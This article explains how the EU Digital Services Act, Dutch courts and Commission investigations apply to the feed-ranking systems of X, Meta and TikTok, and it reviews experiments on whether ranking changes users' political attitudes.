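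In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released code for a replacement ranking system built on the same kind of model as its chatbot Grok. X said it had removed nearly all the hand-written rules and let the model learn what was relevant from each user's past behaviour. The final score was still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but this release omitted the numerical weights, which the 2023 release had included.

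### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Six of its articles matter most for recommender systems.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main ranking criteria, and why some matter more than others, in its terms of service; if it offers several feeds, make it easy to choose between them |
| 34 | Assess each year how its service, including its recommender systems, could spread illegal content or harm rights, elections, health or minors |
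| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations of its algorithms, and give qualified researchers access to data |

Article 27 covers all online platforms except those run by small companies. The other duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first of these had to comply from August 2023.

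Much of the wording of the law's Article 27 comes from a 2019 EU regulation that made online marketplaces tell sellers how they ranked products, so merchants' complaints had a large influence on it. Article 34's provision on elections is closer to the warnings of 2016.

None of these articles requires a company to publish its weights, or to explain to a user why one post appeared above another. Article 38 instead lets users leave the profiled feed without having to understand it. The alternative feed doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could, for example, show everyone in a country the same popular posts.

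### What the yearly audits examine

Under the European Commission's rules, an auditor grades a platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms, including X, received negative overall opinions in the first round of audits, published in late 2024, but a negative opinion may result from duties unrelated to ranking.

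Articles 27 and 38 are the easiest to audit. An auditor can compare the criteria in the terms of service with the company's internal documents, then open the app and look for the feed that doesn't use profiling. The duties to assess and reduce risks are much harder to audit because there is no agreed standard for a good assessment. In several reports, the auditors relied on definitions and benchmarks that the company had supplied. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least useful on the most disputed questions. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

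TikTok's 2025 risk report shows the kind of evidence auditors have to work with. In it, TikTok accepted that watching many similar videos could harm people even if each video followed its rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks": medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The main safeguard was software that spaces out similar videos, but the report didn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerated. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules. Isola points out that these removals can't show whether the spacing software works, because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules.

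A company can also leave a system out of its report. X integrated Grok into its platform, and in late 2025 and early 2026 users prompted it to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and she argues that the law required X to include it. The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026.

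As with New York's hiring audits, a poor result doesn't stop anyone from using the system. But a platform has to respond to its auditor's recommendations, and the Commission receives the report and can investigate. So far, the Commission's investigations have produced more specific criticism of ranking than the audits have.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were authentic, that its advertising library was unreliable and incomplete, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

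None of the breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The third comes closest to the original warnings, because researchers need such data to find out what a secret algorithm does. X had 90 working days to fix that breach, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported.

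X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission's spokesman said it was ready to defend its position in court. The Commission also has a separate investigation of X's recommender system, which it extended in January 2026 to cover the move to Grok-based ranking. That investigation had not led to a fine by September 2026.

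### The Dutch order on Meta's feeds

The clearest change to a news feed came from a national court. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them or moved to another section.

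On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this breached Articles 27 and 38. It ordered Meta to remember the user's choice and to make the option easy to reach. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the judges' view that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". Meta asked the court to limit any orders to the period before the election, which was less than four weeks away. It also said it would need six to twelve months to carry them out, so granting both requests would have changed nothing.

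Another judgment gave the company until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. Bits of Freedom checked the changes itself, and its policy adviser Rejo Zenger writes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that the group had never used Meta's apps as much as in those months.

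In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided in March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders. It kept the penalty for disobeying them at €100,000 a day but doubled the maximum to €10 million, because it found the old limit too weak an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's 2025 revenue averaged more than €100,000 every 20 seconds. The court rejected the group's complaint that the small downward arrow leading to Instagram's other feed was too obscure, because such arrows commonly open menus.

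The orders are in force, but they are interim measures and apply only in the Netherlands. In that appeal, Meta withdrew its objection to the finding that it had broken the law, but it said it still disagreed and would contest the point in full proceedings. In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. Meta maintains that the European Commission and other European regulators should handle the matter, rather than national courts.

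The case passes the third step of the five-step test because Meta carried out the order, but whether it passes the fourth is uncertain. Fabbri asks whether users who get more control will use it. The Commission seems not to have known either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

### The 2026 findings on design and "rabbit holes"

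The Commission's main cases about recommender systems are still at the preliminary stage, when it sets out its objections and the company can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its objections, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026 the Commission issued such findings against TikTok for addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. TikTok called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

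On 10 July the Commission made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook. In its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night. It added that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time limits, and that only parents with enough time and technical skill could use its controls well. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, according to Hajdari's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) called the case's legal basis "contestable".

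The findings of 6 November against TikTok deal most directly with ranking. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. This feedback loop resembles the one Lum and Isaac simulated with police patrols, because the system collects more evidence about whatever it already shows. If a teenager lingers on a few videos about dieting, she may soon see hundreds, and her viewing then looks like a strong interest in dieting.

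*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that European officials spent two and a half years building their tools for investigating platforms. To investigate TikTok, they obtained its internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, to show that repetition could do harm by itself. They concluded that TikTok's spacing software did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see instead of signals such as how long they watch.

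One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". ProPublica had also tested COMPAS without that access, but its reporters published their data and method. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't learn to pass the tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the findings. TikTok has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

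TikTok had experimental evidence that no outsider could have gathered. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company made changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users, so it could compare users with and without the safeguard. The control group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him.

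| Case | Does it concern ranking? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million fine (December 2025) | No | Final Commission decision; court challenge pending |
| Meta's feed choice, Netherlands (October 2025) | Yes | Interim order in force; Supreme Court appeal pending |
| TikTok, addictive design (February 2026) | In part | Preliminary |
| Meta, addictive design (July 2026) | In part | Preliminary |
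| TikTok, "rabbit holes" (November 2026) | Yes | Preliminary |
| Meta, scam advertisements (December 2026) | No | Preliminary |

The last case, announced on 3 December, suggests that annual risk reports may achieve little by themselves. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four reports.

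### From news to children

In 2016 the main worry about feeds was that a secret algorithm might mislead voters. In 2026 the leading cases are about compulsive scrolling, body image and teenagers' sleep. The European Commission did open an investigation in December 2024 into whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender system during Romania's presidential election, but its most detailed objections to ranking concern mental health.

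Harm to children is probably easier to act on. Politicians of all parties want to protect children, whereas a regulator who tells a platform to show less of a certain kind of political content will look like a censor. The next EU law is likely to focus on children too. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

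US law gives platforms more protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression that the First Amendment can protect. It left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A federal version of Article 38 would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. A 2019 Senate bill that would have required platforms to offer a feed that didn't use personal data never became law.

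Lawsuits about children have had more effect there. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit American teenagers to two hours a day, according to Business AM's *Miljardenschikking met Meta zet wereldwijde aanpak sociale media op scherp* (2026). A time limit reduces how much of the feed teenagers see without changing how Meta ranks it. European officials similarly said that a settlement between TikTok and Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

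### Does ranking change what people believe?

The early warnings assumed that ranking could change people's political views, and researchers have since tested this with large experiments. The first, which needed Meta's cooperation, covered 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in the three months around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who published the study in *Science* in 2023, randomly moved some users to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

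Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes, which counts against the simplest version of the warning. The results also suggest that the 2020 ranking was limiting some unreliable content, so a chronological feed isn't necessarily better for news.

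A 2024 critique in the same journal, by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, questioned the comparison. Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. The critics estimated that these measures cut users' exposure to it by at least 24%, so the control group's ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual. Guess and colleagues stood by their results but accepted that a different version of the algorithm might have produced different ones. The trial is therefore good evidence about Facebook's feed in late 2020, though weaker for other periods.

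In November 2025 *Science* published an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran on X without the platform's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension. When a participant opened X, the extension used a language model to check posts for hostility to the other party and antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved such posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

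After ten days, participants who saw less of this content felt warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more felt colder. Each change was about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers noted that a change of this size normally takes about three years in the United States. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. But the experiment isolated one kind of content, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

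A 2026 study in *Nature* may explain why the Facebook trial found so little. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They were also about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other side did not change significantly.

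Participants who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not become more liberal. The ranked feed had promoted posts by conservative activists, and people who saw them had started following those accounts, which still appeared in the chronological feed. The Facebook trial only tested turning ranking off for people who had used it for years, so it could have missed a similar effect.

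These results apply to X in 2023, before its Grok-based system, and other platforms may promote different accounts. But they suggest a limit to the choice that Article 38 guarantees and the Dutch court enforced. When a user switches to a chronological feed, the algorithm no longer chooses which posts she sees, but she still sees posts from accounts that it led her to follow.
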